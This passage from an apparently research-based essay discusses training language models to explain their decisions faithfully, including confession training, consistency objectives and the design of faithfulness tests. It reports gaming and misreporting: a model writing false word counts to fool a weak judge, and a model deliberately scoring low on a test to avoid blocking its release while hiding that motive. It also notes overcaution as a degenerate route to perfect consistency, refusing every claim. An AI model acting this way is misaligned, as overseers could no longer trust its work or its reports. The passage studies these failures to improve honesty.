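The low rate of false alarms shows that the model wasn't just claiming that every cue had influenced it. It might still have learned a general theory of how models behave, for instance that they tend to follow hints on questions they find hard. Hase and Potts's results don't settle whether it did, because they were trying to make reasoning more informative, not testing for self-knowledge. Researchers could test this by training a different model on the same examples and checking whether it predicts equally well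 which of the original model's answers the cues had changed.

### Confessions

A model has little incentive to admit a fault if the admission lowers its score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that conflict. After a version of GPT-5 had answered a request, the researchers asked it for a separate confession, in which it had to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it had followed each one, and note any uncertainties. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could affect the reward for the answer.

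On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it 4.4 percent of the time. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unadmitted would be higher. OpenAI found that most of these failures came from confusion, for example when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might be honest even when it could fool the judge. If a model can solve a programming task properly 10 percent of the time, but can fake a solution well enough to pass 50 percent of the time, faking earns more reward. A confession that denies the trick might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that confesses honestly can point to the faked code. As long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half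 the time, they earn more reward than denials.

Researchers tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model was asked for sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths because the judge accepted the false count. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these still became more honest during training, and the model eventually admitted almost every failure.

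The argument is weaker for reasons. A model that miscounted its words can point to the sentence as evidence, but the refund assistant has no comparable evidence that the amount caused a refusal, and a judge may be easier to convince with "fairness" than with the truth. The assistant could honestly confess that it broke an instruction to pay for damage and still not say why. Barak and colleagues saw something similar when a model deliberately did badly on a test because a high score would have stopped its release. The model admitted giving wrong answers but often didn't admit that it did so to keep its score low. Monitors trying to tell whether a hint had influenced an answer often did worse when they read confessions than when they read the chain of thought.

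It is also unclear how much confessions depend on self-knowledge, because a competent auditor with the same transcript might find the same faults. Barak and colleagues plan to compare a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) leaves the same question open. It trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, and the model then tended to admit to hidden objectives too. The honesty transferred broadly, but the model was pursuing an objective it had been given, so it didn't have to discover its own motive.

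### When the test becomes the target

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can learn to pass faithfulness tests without becoming generally faithful. If the manager's tests change only amounts and receipts, the assistant can learn to cite amounts and receipts correctly. It may also be more generous to customers who spell well, but it would not be penalized for leaving that out. It would then be fitting its explanations to the manager's test results instead of the annotators' labels.

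The failures of transfer fit this objection. Models learned to report the influence of cues that favoured an option but not of cues against one, and to report on some neurons but not neighbouring ones. But Hase and Potts's models also improved on cues absent from their training, so they had learned more than a list of phrases. Training seems to teach a skill that covers similar causes, but developers can't assume that the next important cause will be similar to those used in training.

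Training can also teach a model to write explanations that satisfy whatever scores them without being accurate. A simulator or judge is itself a language model, and may respond to wording as well as content. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that people are especially easy to persuade with plausible explanations, and advise using human feedback sparingly when training for consistency. Developers who let people decide whether a reason matches an action are again partly rewarding plausibility.

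### Changing the action to fit the reason

Pres and colleagues propose making consistency a general training objective. Developers usually score each output by itself. A consistency score, φ, instead looks at several outputs together, and is 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't. Training then maximizes

usual objective + λ × average φ

The outputs could be a refusal to pay a claim, the explanation "I would have paid if the claim had been for 180 dollars", and the decision on the same claim at 180 dollars. Pres and colleagues present this as a framework that covers much existing work, including the training by Li's group, rather than as a new experiment.

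They describe two ways to use it. "Self-description" changes what a model says to fit what it does, while "self-alignment" changes what it does to fit what it says. The score alone doesn't determine which will happen. In the refund case, either change would make the explanation perfectly faithful:

| | Amount affects decision | Amount cited | Fairness affects decision | Fairness cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
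| Before training | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The explanation changes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The behaviour changes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Hase and Potts aimed for the first kind of change but saw the second in two of their eight comparisons. In those two, simulators became better at predicting the model because its answers had become more consistent. Hase and Potts could tell because a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved.

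A change in behaviour would be welcome if the stated reason is better than the real one. A shop that wants fair decisions would rather have an assistant that acts on fairness than one that admits to an arbitrary limit. Li and colleagues suggest deliberately training models to match their stated reasons, since an explanation can be a good standard even when it is a false description. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on good reasons can improve conduct.

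Training the behaviour to match the explanation would be unwelcome if the behaviour was sound and only the explanation was wrong. Suppose the assistant recognizes fraud from a pattern it can't describe, and gives "no receipt" as its reason each time. If training makes the receipt decisive, the shop will start paying fraudsters who attach one.

Changing the assistant's behaviour also doesn't help a manager who wants to know why it refused earlier claims. And the change may apply only to the cases that the tests cover, so the limit may still apply elsewhere. Pres and colleagues add that a model can become consistent but useless by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. An assistant would get a perfect score for consistency if it refused every claim and said that nothing would have changed its decision.

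### Designing the training

Asking the model what would have changed its decision is the best-supported practical choice. A model asked "Why did you refuse?" may cite a value, but if it is asked "What would have made you pay?", the shop can check its answer by editing the file. Li's group and Guo's group both trained models on questions of this form, with large gains. But their questions named the feature, as in "if the hint were removed", and answering such questions is much easier than identifying the feature unprompted. The shop should therefore ask open questions too. It should also allow answers that name two features together, since a claim that is both late and expensive might still be refused if only one fault were corrected.

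Developers should also reward the reason separately from the act. If one score covers both, an assistant that has wrongly refused a claim can regain some points with a good excuse, and loses points by admitting the truth. The confession experiments support separating the rewards, particularly the one with the weak judge. Separate rewards still train the same weights, so training a model to explain its decisions can change them. A penalty like Guo and colleagues' helps limit changes in behaviour, and developers can check whether it worked by comparing decisions before and after training. When the causes form a short, known list, developers can instead restrict which ones the model may cite, as Huynh and colleagues did with facial movements.

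Developers should keep some causes out of training so that they can test whether the model reports them. Hase and Potts's results show that holding out new examples of a familiar kind isn't enough. If the shop trains its assistant to report amounts and dates, it should test a different sort of influence, such as spelling, and one that works in the opposite direction, such as a note that makes the assistant more likely to pay. Tang and colleagues' results are a reason to test altered internal values too, if the shop can access them.

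The case for letting models say "I do not know why" is more indirect. Tang and colleagues found that models couldn't learn to report some of their internal signals well, and a model that has to explain an effect it can't detect can only guess. OpenAI's confessions include a place for uncertainties, and the company notes that some training data rewards a confident guess over an admission of doubt. These findings don't show that models allowed to say "I do not know" would give fewer false reasons.

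The scoring would matter. If a correct reason earns 1 point, a false one costs *c* points and "I do not know" earns 0, a model that is right with probability *p* gains by giving a reason only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With no penalty for false reasons, a model always expects a higher score from guessing than from saying it doesn't know. With a penalty of 3 points, guessing is better only if the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. A very large penalty would teach the model to say it doesn't know every time, even about causes it could have reported. Developers can check for this by planting a preference that the model has already shown it can describe, and seeing whether it still describes it.
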